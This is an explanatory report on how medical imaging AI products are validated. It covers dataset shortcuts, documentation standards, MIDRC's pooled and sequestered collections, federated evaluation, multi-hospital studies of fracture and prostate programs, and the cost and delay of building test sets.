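Even a collection with no copies and no shared patients may contain clues to the diagnosis outside the picture. Toufah and colleagues checked for these by training simple classifiers on information that should be unrelated to cancer, such as an image's width and height. These classifiers should have an AUC of about 0.5. They decided to stop and investigate any dataset where the AUC reached 0.60.

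| Dataset | What the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD (Saudi Arabia), Kaggle copy | Image dimensions | 0.979 |
| The same, after resizing | Four measures of sharpness and contrast | 0.847 |
| CMMD (China), whole dataset | Which of its two parts the patient was in | 0.775 |
| CMMD, first part only | Serial number in the patient code | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM | Image dimensions | 0.654 |
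| INbreast | Image dimensions | 0.486 |

In KAU-BCMD, no image radiologists graded suspicious had the same dimensions as any image graded normal. Developers usually resize images before training, which removes this difference, but the two groups still differed enough in sharpness and contrast to be separated fairly well. A network trained on this dataset could therefore score highly by detecting these differences, without learning anything about breasts.

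The first part of CMMD passed the checks the team had planned, with 0.500 for dimensions and 0.581 for sharpness and contrast, but it almost completely failed a check on patient numbers that the team added later. This result alone doesn't make image scores on CMMD wrong, because a network given only pixels has no access to the patient number. But it suggests that somebody numbered the benign and malignant cases in separate runs, and anything else that changed between the runs could become a shortcut. Also, software with access to the file names could get nearly every answer right.

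Toufah and colleagues present the 0.60 limit as a screening rule, and a dataset that passes may still contain shortcuts. Their conclusion about CBIS-DDSM depends on averaging over 20 random splits, a choice they made after seeing the results. The dataset passed on its official splits.

### Documenting quality

Several groups have tried to standardise what dataset builders report. TRAM-AI, a checklist published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, covers whether engineers can use a public dataset. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a panel of 33 experts started with 16 items and kept 14 that at least 75% of the panel rated both critical and feasible. When the panel tried the checklist on 10 public datasets, nine had removed identifying information and nine linked each image to a patient. Three had standard partition keys, which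 assign patients to the training and test sets, and one had an automated check that its archive was complete and undamaged.

These ten datasets are probably better than the ones many developers use. Nine came from trusted repositories, whereas the kidney and retina copies described above came without patient identifiers. With only ten datasets, each one accounts for ten percentage points, so the figures are a rough guide.

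VIDS, an open standard from the company Princeton Medical Systems, replaces the human reviewer with a program. In *VIDS*, Muthu and Shalen (2026) describe 21 rules that the program checks in seconds. The rules cover folder layout, file names, who labelled each image and with what tool, agreement between labellers, and the split between training and test data. Muthu and Shalen write that VIDS "enforces that quality is documented, not that quality is good", and that a bad dataset in their format would at least be visibly bad.

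Some requirements are light. A label needs only an identifier for the labeller and the name of the software to pass. The listed rule on data splits requires only that the file describing them exists, so a split that puts the same patient on both sides could pass.

Muthu and Shalen also scored four well-known datasets against 22 features of their format, VIDS. The scores ran from 20% for CheXpert, the Stanford chest X-ray collection, to 39% for BraTS. Some points are for following VIDS's own conventions, such as including a marker file, which has little to do with quality. The low scores for recording who made each label, with an average of 8% of this information in usable form, are more informative because testers need it to judge a reference standard.

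Documentation written at release also goes out of date. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that some of CheXpert's creators later wrote a detailed datasheet, but the original dataset page doesn't link to it. They propose a continuously updated public review, and their demonstration connects 16 datasets to 24 later findings and additions. They have no process yet for checking contributions. None of these tools replaces checks like Toufah's on the images themselves, since a dataset can be fully documented and still have image dimensions that reveal the diagnosis.

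### When cleaning makes the test too easy

To demonstrate their standard, Muthu and Shalen converted 100 lung CT scans from an existing public collection, and the result passes all 21 rules. They chose the scans with the thinnest slices, which show small nodules most clearly, and outlined only the nodules that at least two of four radiologists had marked. This left 11 patients with no outlines. These choices are harmless for showing how a file format works, but a test set built this way would leave out blurrier scans and disputed nodules, and a model that flagged a nodule in one of those 11 patients would be scored as wrong.

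Patients who can't hold their breath or keep still produce blurred scans, and they are often the sickest. Deliberately discarding these scans creates a spectrum effect, just as leaving out early disease does.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand to check photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The developers had set a high bar for image quality so that the system would not guess from bad photographs. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken. After a rejection, the nurse had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. A test set of clear photographs would not have shown how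 often the system rejected images in these clinics or how those rejections affected patients.

How to count patients whose photographs the system rejects depends on what the clinic does with them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The system rejects photographs from 200 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. That share is higher than in the whole group because conditions such as cataracts, which spoil photographs, are common in patients with the disease. On the other 800 patients, the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

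| How testers count the 200 refused patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90% | 90% |
| As flagged, because the clinic sends them to a specialist | 93% | 73% |
| As cleared, because they go home with no further test | 63% | 92% |

Studies on cleaned data report the first row, which does not describe any real clinic. Under the Thai rule, the system sends 336 patients to specialists instead of 136, and the share of them who are ill falls from 46% to 28%. If refused patients go home, the system misses 37 of the 100 ill patients. Testers should publish the refusal rate separately for ill and healthy patients, along with the accuracy on accepted images, so that each hospital can calculate the results under its own rules. They also need a reference diagnosis for the refused patients, which has to come from another examination because the photograph is unreadable.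 Where staff can retake a photograph, testers should use the last attempt.

Testers should still repair or remove files whose faults come from the dataset rather than the clinic, such as a file cut short during download or a knee image filed as a chest. They should keep images with blur, poor exposure or pacemakers, because these will keep turning up at the clinic.

Whether testers should correct inverted X-rays, in which black and white are swapped, depends on whether the product is meant to handle them. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence model for pneumonia from chest radiography* describes a small network placed in front of the pneumonia model to detect inverted images. If a product includes a check like this, the test set should contain inverted images, because correcting them beforehand would leave part of the product untested. If the hospital's own system corrects them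 before the product receives them, testers should do the same.

Testers who exclude images should write down the rule before anyone runs the model, and whoever applies it should not see the model's answers. Otherwise they could easily find reasons to exclude the images the model got wrong. Testers can also use an automatic score such as AutoQC's to flag images instead of deleting them, and report accuracy separately for the flagged images, though these may not include a scratched film.

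## How does collection across many hospitals work, and what does it fix?

Even with good quality control, one hospital's images can't represent those of other hospitals. Testers who want images from several hospitals can copy them into a central collection, send the model to each hospital and leave the images there, or study a single product at a few hospitals at once.

### Central pooling at MIDRC

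MIDRC, the US repository that began with COVID-19 images, is a partnership of the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. A contributing hospital has to find the eligible patients, export their scans and records, and remove the identifiers listed in the "safe harbor" rule of US privacy law before sending the data. The hospital keeps the intervals between each patient's scans and tests, so researchers can still tell, for example, that an X-ray came two days after a positive test.

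The hospital uploads the files through a portal run by one of the two radiology societies. MIDRC then checks image quality and harmonises the metadata by translating every hospital's field names and codes into one vocabulary (one hospital may record sex as "F" and another as "2"). By spring 2024, hospitals had submitted 309,270 imaging studies and MIDRC had released 172,889, according to MIDRC's *Real world assessment of AI performance towards accelerating development and clinical deployment* (2024). If MIDRC withheld a fifth of the submitted studies for testing, it would have about 247,000 to release, so roughly 75,000 of those were probably still being checked or held back for competitions.

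Baughan and colleagues describe a program that divides each new batch of patients between the open collection and the sequestered one, which developers never see. It first sends new images of patients already in MIDRC to the collection that holds their old ones, so that no patient ends up in both. It sorts everyone else into strata, groups of patients who have the same hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity. Within each stratum, it randomly assigns about 80% of patients to the open collection and 20% to the sequestered one.

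A simple random draw would also give two similar collections on average, but any single draw can be lopsided. Baughan and colleagues split the same 5,000 patients 2,000 times with their program and measured how much each group's share of the sequestered patients varied. The standard formula for drawing 1,000 patients out of 5,000 gives the variation to expect without strata:

| Group | Patients out of 5,000 | Typical error, simple random draw (points) | Typical error, stratified draw (points) |
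|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,568 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Black or African American | 1,386 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Asian | 294 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 17 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Stratifying cuts the error by more than half for the large groups but doesn't reduce it for the smallest. The features in this simulation have 9,072 possible combinations, more than there were patients, and many strata therefore held only one or two people. Strata that small can't be split 80/20, so the program assigns their patients at random. Even a perfect split would give the sequestered side only three or four of the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients, far too few to measure a model's accuracy for them.

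The MIDRC team also checked the actual division of 54,185 patients, which put 41,556 (77%) in the open collection and 12,629 (23%) in the sequestered one. They grouped patients by combinations of COVID-19 status, age, race and sex, and compared each group with an exact 77/23 split. About three quarters of the groups were within 15 patients of it, and the median difference was 3.6. The two collections therefore resemble each other closely on these characteristics, but Whitney and colleagues' comparison with the census gave mixed results on whether they resemble the country's population.

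The close resemblance between MIDRC's open and sequestered collections has a drawback. Because MIDRC stratifies by hospital, every hospital with enough patients contributes to both. A developer who trains on the open images and tests on the sequestered ones is running an internal validation, though a very secure one. The same test is external for a developer who trained on other data. MIDRC could offer both an external test by sequestering all the patients from a few hospitals.

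### Running a model on images nobody can see

When a developer asks for a test on the sequestered collection, MIDRC plans to draw a sample that suits the product's intended patients and return only summary results, because results for each patient would help the developer work out the answers.

A 2023 competition run by MIDRC is a good example of how this works, although its test images came from a reserve kept for competitions, not from the part sequestered for FDA reviews. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes the task, which was to rate the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays from 0 to 24, based on how much of each lung was cloudy and how dense the cloudiness was. Entrants received 2,079 scored X-rays for training. They packed each finished model into a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and sent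 it to the organisers.

The organisers ran the containers on their own platform. In the first phase, entrants could check that their container worked on 12 practice images. In the second, they saw their scores on 197 hidden images used for tuning. In the final phase, each entrant could submit up to three models for the 814 test images, and nobody saw their test scores until the competition closed.

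The nine models in the final test had agreement with the reference scores of 0.739 to 0.885, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The radiologists who scored the test images agreed with each other less, at 0.68 to 0.74. This doesn't mean the best model read the images better than they did, because the reference was based on the medians of three radiologists' readings per image, which cancels some of the individual errors. Comparing a model with this reference is therefore an easier test than comparing one radiologist with another.

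Here too, the organisers discarded usable data, leaving out 256 of 1,267 fully scored X-rays so that the entrants' tuning and test images would match the demographics of COVID-19 cases nationally and have similar spreads of severity. They later wrote that hospitalised patients might have been a better population to match.

Developers can still learn about hidden images if they test on them often enough. A developer who tests twenty versions of a model and keeps the best has tuned on the hidden data. Sourlos and colleagues suggest limiting the number of runs or drawing different cases each time, though they cite a study of Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting to repeatedly used test sets. MIDRC researchers have proposed tracking the average number of times each image has appeared in a test, to see when a collection is becoming overused.

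### Federated evaluation

In federated evaluation, each hospital keeps its images and receives the model to test on them. Federated learning also trains the model this way. The best-known system for federated evaluation is MedPerf, an open framework from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

A MedPerf test uses three software containers. One converts a hospital's files into a common format and checks them, another holds the model, and the last scores the model's answers against the hospital's labels. Each hospital downloads the containers, runs them on its own computers and looks at the scores before deciding whether to send them back. The developer never receives an image, and the organisers see only the results.

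The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative, a network of hospitals that study brain tumours, used this approach in its 2022 competition for programs that outline tumours on MRI. The entries ran on scans at 32 institutions around the world. They did well on average but failed badly on some of the data, and a test on a few famous public collections could easily have missed those failures.

A single health system can use the same idea to test a product before buying it. In *ClinValAI*, Ramwala, Lowry and colleagues (2024) argue for this because a vendor may not want to hand over its software before a sale, the hospital can't give images to a company without the patients' consent, and outside testing services are expensive. Their framework runs the vendor's container inside the hospital's own cloud account, with a licence file that lets the vendor control who uses it.

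Ramwala and colleagues tried it on Mirai, an open-source model that predicts five-year breast cancer risk from a mammogram. They used 26,449 screening examinations of 14,291 women at four imaging facilities in Washington State, of which 543 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within five years. The researchers got the diagnoses by linking the examinations to the state cancer registry. A company would have found this very hard to do by itself, because the linking requires patients' identities.

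Most of the framework deals with files, not the model. Before scoring, a program compares the images with a list of those expected and checks for damaged files, missing pixels and unsupported machines. After scoring, another program checks for examinations that have no result, so that failures aren't left out of the average unnoticed. If a header doesn't record whether an image shows the left or right breast, the framework fills it in from other fields, including the free-text description of the series. This is convenient but risky, because AutoQC found that such descriptions were often missing from chest X-ray files and sometimes wrong.

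Federated evaluation requires more from a hospital than pooling does. The hospital needs a computer that can run the model, someone who can fix it when it fails, and staff to label the images. The people comparing hospitals can't look at the images, so when the model scores poorly at one hospital, it is hard for them to tell whether the model failed or, for example, the conversion program flipped the scans. Sending an older, well-understood model along with the new one helps. If both do very poorly at the same hospital, the files or the labels are the more likely cause.

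Testers also need results that they can combine across hospitals. They can add up each hospital's counts of true and false positives and negatives to calculate overall sensitivity and specificity. A pooled AUC would require the model's score for every patient, but losing it matters little because a model can inflate it by recognising which hospital an image came from. Each hospital can instead return its own AUC, and testers can combine these using random-effects pooling.

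### One product at three hospitals

Researchers can also collect images from several hospitals to answer a question about one product. For example, a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 tested RBfracture, a commercial program that marks broken bones on X-rays of the limbs and pelvis.

Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2025) report that in that earlier version, university hospitals in Copenhagen, Berlin and Rotterdam each collected 500 consecutive examinations of patients aged 21 or over with a suspected fracture. The hospitals also collected the referral notes, the radiology reports and the reports of any CT or MRI scan in the following two weeks. One specialist radiologist marked the fractures on all 1,500 examinations, a trained reader at each hospital independently marked that hospital's 500, and another radiologist settled the differences. The product's threshold was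 fixed in advance and not adjusted to the local images.

AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* reports AUCs of 0.90 in Copenhagen, 0.91 in Berlin and 0.95 in Rotterdam, with sensitivities of 80% to 86% and specificities of 93% to 96%. In a second part of the study, 12 clinicians each read 500 examinations from their own hospital with and without the program. With it, their sensitivity rose by 11 percentage points and their specificity hardly changed.

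The data are not enough to support the published conclusion that the program's accuracy did not differ between hospitals. If a third of the patients at each hospital had a fracture, the gap between 80% and 86% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 14 points. In the congress version, the AUC was also significantly higher in Rotterdam than at the other two hospitals.

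Sensitivity for wrists, hands and fingers was clearly lower at one hospital (75%) than at the other two (91% and 94%). Comparing many subgroups will turn up some gaps by chance, but in the congress version only three of the six body regions had at least 20 fractures at every hospital, so this gap is unlikely to be a chance result picked from dozens of comparisons. The cause can't be determined from this study. The hospitals collected their images in 2018, 2021 and 2022, so the gap could come from the year, the machines, the patients or the second reader.

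Testing consecutive patients can reveal where a program performs poorly. In a larger Danish study, Bruun and Müller tested a commercial fracture program on 2,783 consecutive patients at seven hospitals, 948 of whom had a fracture. Overall sensitivity was 89% and specificity 88%, but specificity was only 57% on examinations that showed an old fracture. The three-hospital study excluded follow-up images and patients with a cast or metalwork near the injury. This probably removed many old fractures and may help explain that study's higher specificity. The two specificities can't be used to compare products, because the Danish labels came from clinical reports, unlike those in the three-hospital study, and the Danish abstract doesn't name the program.

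### One product across three trials

The largest recent example is a study of PI-CAI-2B, a program that looks for prostate cancer on MRI. Its developers trained it on more than 18,000 examinations from 26 cities in 14 countries. They then tested it on patients from three earlier clinical trials in other cities. The plan for the study is in Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, and the results, published in *Radiology*, are summarised by Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist*:

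| Trial | Setting | Patients | Share with no biopsy or follow-up result | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Men with suspected cancer, 18 cities in 11 countries | 476 | 33% | 0.86 |
| STHLM3-MRI | Screening in Stockholm, MRI after a blood test | 1,108 | 67% | 0.89 |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | Screening in and around London, MRI as a first test | 390 | 59% | 0.84 |

Many of the men have no biopsy result because doctors seldom biopsy a man whose MRI looks normal. Saha and colleagues therefore used agreement, rather than accuracy, as their main measure. They asked whether the program agrees with each man's diagnosis at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would. For men without a biopsy, that diagnosis comes from at least two expert radiologists reading the MRI. Using these readings keeps every patient in the analysis and so avoids verification bias, but a tumour that the program and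 the experts all miss counts as agreement.

In PRIME, the program agreed with the diagnosis in 83.0% of men, compared with an estimated 67.4% for an average radiologist. In PROSTAGRAM, the figures were 87.7% and 72.8%. Under the protocol, the radiologist estimates come from an earlier experiment in which 62 radiologists read 400 examinations from Dutch and Norwegian hospitals, with adjustments for how common cancer is in each trial. The gap in PRIME therefore doesn't compare the program with the doctors who treated the men in that trial. The researchers conclude only that the program performed comparably to standard-of-care readings.

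The effect on biopsies differed sharply between the two screening trials. At a threshold chosen for high specificity, the program found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in Stockholm but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London it found a similar number of cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. Either result alone would have misled a buyer in the other city. The program may behave differently on the two groups of men, but the radiologists also differed, and any program will seem to recommend too many biopsies when compared with a team that seldom recommends them.

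These were all past examinations. A University College London team has since launched PARADIGM, a prospective international trial of AI on prostate MRI, according to MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026).

### Privacy, checking and cost

| | Central pooling | Federated evaluation | Study of one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Images leave the hospital without names; nobody can recall them once they are public | Images stay; only scores leave | A named team sees the images, usually under an agreement |
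| Who can check a suspicious result | Anyone with access to the collection | Only the hospital's own staff | The study team |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the organiser | Mostly each hospital | The study's funder |
| Reuse for another product | Easy | Possible while hospitals keep their computers and labels ready | Depends on whether the hospitals agree |

Pooling images is expensive. OpenGrants' *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) Year 3* lists a federal award of $15.04 million to the University of Chicago. That is about $49 for each of the 309,270 studies submitted by spring 2024, but this is only a rough guide because the money also pays for software and research, and MIDRC has had other funding. Spending continues after the images arrive. The US National Institutes of Health's *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026) shows that the agency was looking for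 contractors to support the repository in May 2026.

Studies of one product seem inexpensive by comparison, but they take a lot of expert time. The fracture study needed 3,000 readings to establish the correct answers, not counting any needed to settle disputes, and 12,000 more to measure how much the program helped clinicians. The next fracture product could be tested on the same 1,500 examinations without repeating the first 3,000 readings, if the hospitals agree to share the examinations or run the product themselves.

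Pooled images are clearly easier to audit than images in a federated test. Oakden-Rayner could find the mislabelled emphysema images only because the NIH collection was public, and nobody outside the hospitals could have done that in a federated test. But a sequestered collection loses most of this advantage, since only its managers can see the images. MIDRC's two collections, one open and one sequestered, are a reasonable compromise. Both use the same intake process, so outsiders can audit the open images and expect similar faults in the sequestered ones.

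### Reporting results for each hospital

Whatever the arrangement, testers should publish each hospital's counts and confidence intervals before any average. Pooling hospitals can hide a failure at one of them, and pooling internal patients with external ones is worse. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures*, from September 2026, reports a sensitivity of 97.5% for 1,766 patients, 760 from the internal test set and 1,006 from three external ones. If fractures were equally common in both groups and the model had found every internal one, it would have missed 4.4% of the external ones, compared with 2.5% overall.

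Publishing results by hospital is only useful if each hospital has enough patients. PRIME's 476 men came from 18 cities, or about 26 from each. If a third of them had cancer, a typical city contributed nine cases, and one missed tumour would lower the sensitivity measured there by 11 points. PRIME is therefore a poor guide to any single city, though it is a better guide than the fracture study to the average across many hospitals. The fracture study had 500 patients at each of three hospitals. Those samples were large enough to find the problem with wrists at one hospital, but three hospitals are too few to show how often such problems occur. With a fixed budget, testers can recruit many hospitals to estimate the average and take larger samples at a few of them to find local problems.

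Developers who are still choosing a method can use leave-one-site-out testing. With five hospitals, they train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been left out once. Suppose the five AUCs are 0.90, 0.89, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.74. The average is 0.86, but something about the last hospital makes the model perform much worse there. If the developers had instead pooled all the patients and split them at random, the training data would have included every hospital, and this weakness might never have shown. Zech and colleagues did the equivalent of one round when they trained a network on NIH and Mount Sinai images and tested it on images from Indiana.

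The test is external only if developers don't use patients from the left-out hospital at any step, including choosing the threshold, selecting features and correcting for scanners. In *Metric discordance under MIDOG++ domain shift* (2026), de Souza applies the same design to a public collection of tumour tissue images, and checks the model's confidence and counts as well as its detection accuracy.

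Leave-one-site-out testing evaluates a method of building models rather than a particular model. With five hospitals, it produces five models, and any two share three of their four training hospitals. Their results therefore aren't independent, and a simple standard error will be too small. Developers usually train the model they will sell on all five hospitals, so they need a sixth to test it.

### Correcting for scanners

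Scanners differ, so researchers often adjust images or measurements from different hospitals to look alike before comparing them. This is also called harmonisation, although it is very different from MIDRC's tidying of field names. A popular method, ComBat, began as a way of combining batches of genetic data. For each measurement taken from the images, such as the brightness of a region, it shifts and stretches each hospital's values until they have a common average and spread:

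$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{x - \text{hospital mean}}{\text{hospital spread}} \times \text{overall spread} + \text{overall mean}$$

The full method also pools information across measurements, so that hospitals with few patients don't get extreme corrections. But hospitals differ in their patients as well as their scanners, and the formula can't separate the two kinds of difference, so it may remove real differences between patients.

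Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners. On some measurement, healthy patients average 10 and ill patients 14, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, and a model flags anyone above 12. Half of hospital A's patients are ill, so its average is 12, and a tenth of hospital B's are, so its average is 10.4. A well-meaning tester sees the difference, blames the scanners, and shifts both hospitals to a common average of 11.2:

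| | Sensitivity before | Specificity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (50% ill) | 84% | 84% | 73% | 92% |
| Hospital B (10% ill) | 84% | 84% | 92% | 73% |

The model worked equally well at both hospitals until the correction created a difference. A correction can also hide a real failure at one hospital.

ComBat can avoid this if its input includes which patients are ill, since it then preserves the difference between ill and healthy patients. Researchers studying a disease can provide that information, but people testing a model can't, because they would be using the correct answers to adjust the test images. It is safer to estimate the scanner effect by scanning the same people, or a test object, on both machines, and then apply the correction to everyone.

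Even a correct adjustment can make a test unrealistic. The formula needs data from a batch of the new hospital's patients, which a clinic doesn't have on the day it installs the product. If the product includes a correction step that works on one patient at a time, testers should leave it switched on. If it doesn't, they should test on the images as the hospital produced them. They may also report the harmonised result alongside, to indicate how much of the drop in performance comes from scanners.

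### What more hospitals don't fix

Adding hospitals helps most with faults specific to one hospital, such as a particular marker, scanner or way of taking X-rays. It helps much less when the hospitals resemble each other. All three in the fracture study are university hospitals. Many contributors to other collections are too, because contributing takes research staff, legal advice and spare computers, which small hospitals rarely have.

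The prostate program shows how this can limit a large study. An earlier version of its AI beat a pool of 62 radiologists in a study with 10,207 examinations from four European referral centres. Saha and colleagues write that its accuracy remained unconfirmed for screening, for patients of varied ethnicity, and for clinics with poor images or no standard scanning protocol. The new study addresses screening and, by including training data from hospitals in Nairobi, Hanoi and Guangzhou, begins to address ethnicity. It is weaker on clinics with poor images or no standard protocol, because its test patients came from clinical trials, where hospitals follow a protocol. It also excluded examinations that missed part of the prostate or lacked a required type of image.

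Collecting from more hospitals can also leave gaps in the records, because hospitals may not all record the same information. The prostate study planned to compare accuracy across ethnic groups, but the Stockholm hospitals and the four original Dutch and Norwegian centres hadn't recorded ethnicity. More than half of the external test patients came from Stockholm and can't be included in that comparison.

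Pooling also leaves differences in disease prevalence between hospitals. A model can therefore score better by recognising which hospital an image came from, as the pneumonia networks did, and a positive predictive value averaged over several hospitals may not be accurate for any of them.

Inconsistent labels may be the hardest problem, because hospitals follow different practices. Radiologists in the prostate study scored lesions using three versions of the same guideline. Depending on local practice, a urologist, a radiologist or a supervised trainee took the biopsies, and the number of routine samples ranged from 6 to 16. Sixteen samples are more likely to hit a small tumour than six, so the same man could count as ill at one hospital and healthy at another. A model would then appear to raise more false alarms at the hospital that took fewer samples.

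Testers can reduce this by having at least one reader read examinations from every hospital, as in the fracture study, where one radiologist read all 1,500. For a disease confirmed by biopsy, they can send a sample of each hospital's slides to one laboratory for a second grading. This corrects differences in how pathologists grade cancer, but it can't make up for samples a hospital never took.

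## Why are good validation datasets scarce?

Many public test sets contain images from only one hospital. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, reviewed the datasets behind 458 tasks from 249 medical image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2023. (The figure in their methods section is 241 competitions, with the same number of tasks.) In a typical competition, the organisers publish training images and rank the entries on a common test set. Other researchers then use both as benchmarks for years.

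The median task had data from one centre and two imaging devices. A score on a single centre's data is an internal validation, even if many teams competed. The median test set had 102 cases overall, with a median of 72 for tasks that involved outlining something and 200 for tasks that involved sorting images into categories. Both of these medians by task type are less than a third of what André and colleagues found necessary for a reasonably precise score.

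The US supplied data for 70% of the tasks, China for 16% and Africa for 1%. Reinke and colleagues find that North America is overrepresented about 16-fold relative to its share of the world's population. World population is the wrong comparison for a product meant for American hospitals, but a hospital in Lagos that wants a local test set will find almost nothing. The mix of scans is also unusual, with MRI used in 35% of the tasks even though older adults in the US have about three times as many CT scans and ultrasounds as MRI scans.

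Organisers reported the patients' sex for only 30% of tasks and gave a sufficiently detailed age distribution for 5%. They omitted the scanner type for 43% and the case selection rules for 49%. Without these details, a hospital can't reweight the results to match its own patients.

Competitions are only one source of test data, and the review stops at 2023, but newer public collections are often small too. In May 2026, The Cancer Imaging Archive (2026), a US government repository, announced a bone marrow cancer collection with 67 patients that it said addressed a critical shortage. Other teams put new labels on old images. *AMPLIFAI* (2026), a benchmark for assessing liver lesions on CT, uses scans from four public datasets collected between 2002 and 2022. Reusing scans saves years of work, but many developers may already have trained their models on them.

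### Getting permission

Before researchers can copy an image, an ethics committee usually has to approve the project and the hospital has to agree to terms. In *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data*, Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues (2026) recorded how long approval took for a Scottish study that uses head scans to predict dementia. The national panel that controls access to health data approved the application after 210 days and four rounds. The paperwork exceeded 17,000 words. If the team had applied after winning a one-year research grant, they would have spent 58% of the grant period waiting.

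Scotland is a favourable case because one panel decides for the whole country. *Can I have your data?* (Jwa, Norgaard and Poldrack, 2025) describes a project that asked seven sites in North America and Europe for brain scans of 782 people. Obtaining the data took eight months on average and up to 24. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports that five UK hospitals installing a program to detect spinal fractures needed 5 to 13 months to reach an information governance agreement, and one later withdrew. These hospitals were installing a product rather than sharing images, but the same departments handle both kinds of request.

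The more hospitals a dataset needs, the more likely it is to be delayed. If each of ten hospitals independently has a one-in-five chance of taking more than a year to sign an agreement, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. Testers can start with the hospitals that sign first, but those are likely to be the ones with experienced legal and research staff, which makes the sample less representative.

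Privacy rules also differ between countries. Under US privacy law, a hospital can generally share a scan without further restriction once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a scan labelled with a code remains personal data as long as someone could use additional information to trace the patient. Jwa and colleagues conclude that brain scans prepared by the usual American method would at best count as "pseudonymised" in Europe, so the GDPR would still apply to them. Consent can also limit sharing, because if patients agreed only to a particular study, researchers have an ethical duty to respect that even when the law no longer protects the data.

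### Removing identities

Checking for identifying details takes time because they can be almost anywhere in a file. Camilleri and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 series of images to check their methods, and had to exclude 287 that might have identified the patient. The Scottish panel also approved header fields one by one, so the researchers had only the fields they had asked for.

Head scans have a further problem, because software can reconstruct a face from them. American researchers usually erase the face. The Scottish team instead keeps every image inside a secure computing centre, where approved researchers can run their programs but staff check all results before release. As in a federated evaluation, developers can bring a model to the scans in a container, but outsiders have difficulty checking the labels.

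A single anonymized copy of an imaging archive often cannot meet every project's needs. According to *Secondary use of radiological imaging data*, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began with a fully de-identified research archive. Some projects then needed to link images to patients who had given consent, and requirements varied so widely that the center now removes identifiers separately for each request.

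### Labelling

Labelling takes anything from a minute to an hour per case, depending on what testers need:

| Task | Time per case |
|---|---|
| Reading a radiology report for findings it rules out | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Marking areas of poor blood flow on a lung scan | 3.5 minutes |
| Tracing tubes and devices on a child's chest X-ray | 15.4 minutes, plus 5.5 to check |
| Outlining one organ in a CT scan | 30 to 60 minutes |

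The X-ray figures come from *PCXR-Copilot* (2026), whose team needed about 343 person-hours for a set of about 1,000 images. That is roughly nine weeks of full-time work for one person, but the project lasted ten months, so waiting for people to become available probably took longer than the labelling. The CT figure comes from *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025), and at that rate, outlining five organs in each of 100 scans would take 250 to 500 hours.

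Finding reliable labellers is also difficult. *On the construction of a large-scale database*, which supplies the lung scan figure, describes a team that started with eight trainee specialists and dropped five because of unsatisfactory labels or scheduling conflicts. By November 2024 the team had labelled 1,500 of its 2,485 studies. Strict standards add to the work. The chest X-ray benchmark by Wei and colleagues took 3,000 readings by specialist radiologists to produce 200 test cases, or 15 per case.

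Software can do some of the labelling cheaply. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, from October 2026, estimates that labelling 4,200 radiology reports by hand would take 63 to 126 hours, while GPT-5.3 could do it for about $76 after people spent 6 to 12 hours writing its instructions. But when software draws labels on images, people still have to check them, and there may not be enough money for that. *AI generated annotations for Breast, Brain, Liver, Lungs, and Prostate cancer collections* reports that radiologists checked only about 10% of the tumour and organ outlines that AI programs drew for the US National Cancer Institute's public collections, because the budget was limited.

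Researchers also repeat one another's work. *The Scottish Medical Imaging Archive* points out that when the underlying data are sensitive, technical and legal barriers make it hard to pass one project's reference labels on to the next.

### Making the files match

Hospitals design their image archives for looking up individual patients, so it is easy to find all of one person's scans but not, for example, every brain MRI with thin slices and no contrast dye. A tester who wants those has to rely on the file headers, which can be inconsistent or incomplete. In the 3.37 million MRI series that Camilleri and colleagues studied, the protocol name field had 185,591 different entries. The body part field was blank in 54% of the series, and the rest used variants such as "Head&Neck" and "HEAD_NECK".

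The researchers wrote rules that search the text of several fields for clues to the type of scan, then compared the results with human labels. In the first round, the human labelers could not identify the type of scan for 12% of the series or tell whether the patient had received contrast dye for 15%. After three rounds of correcting both the rules and the labels, the rules found 94% of the scans of each type the team wanted. That figure is probably somewhat too high because the team refined and checked the rules on the same images.

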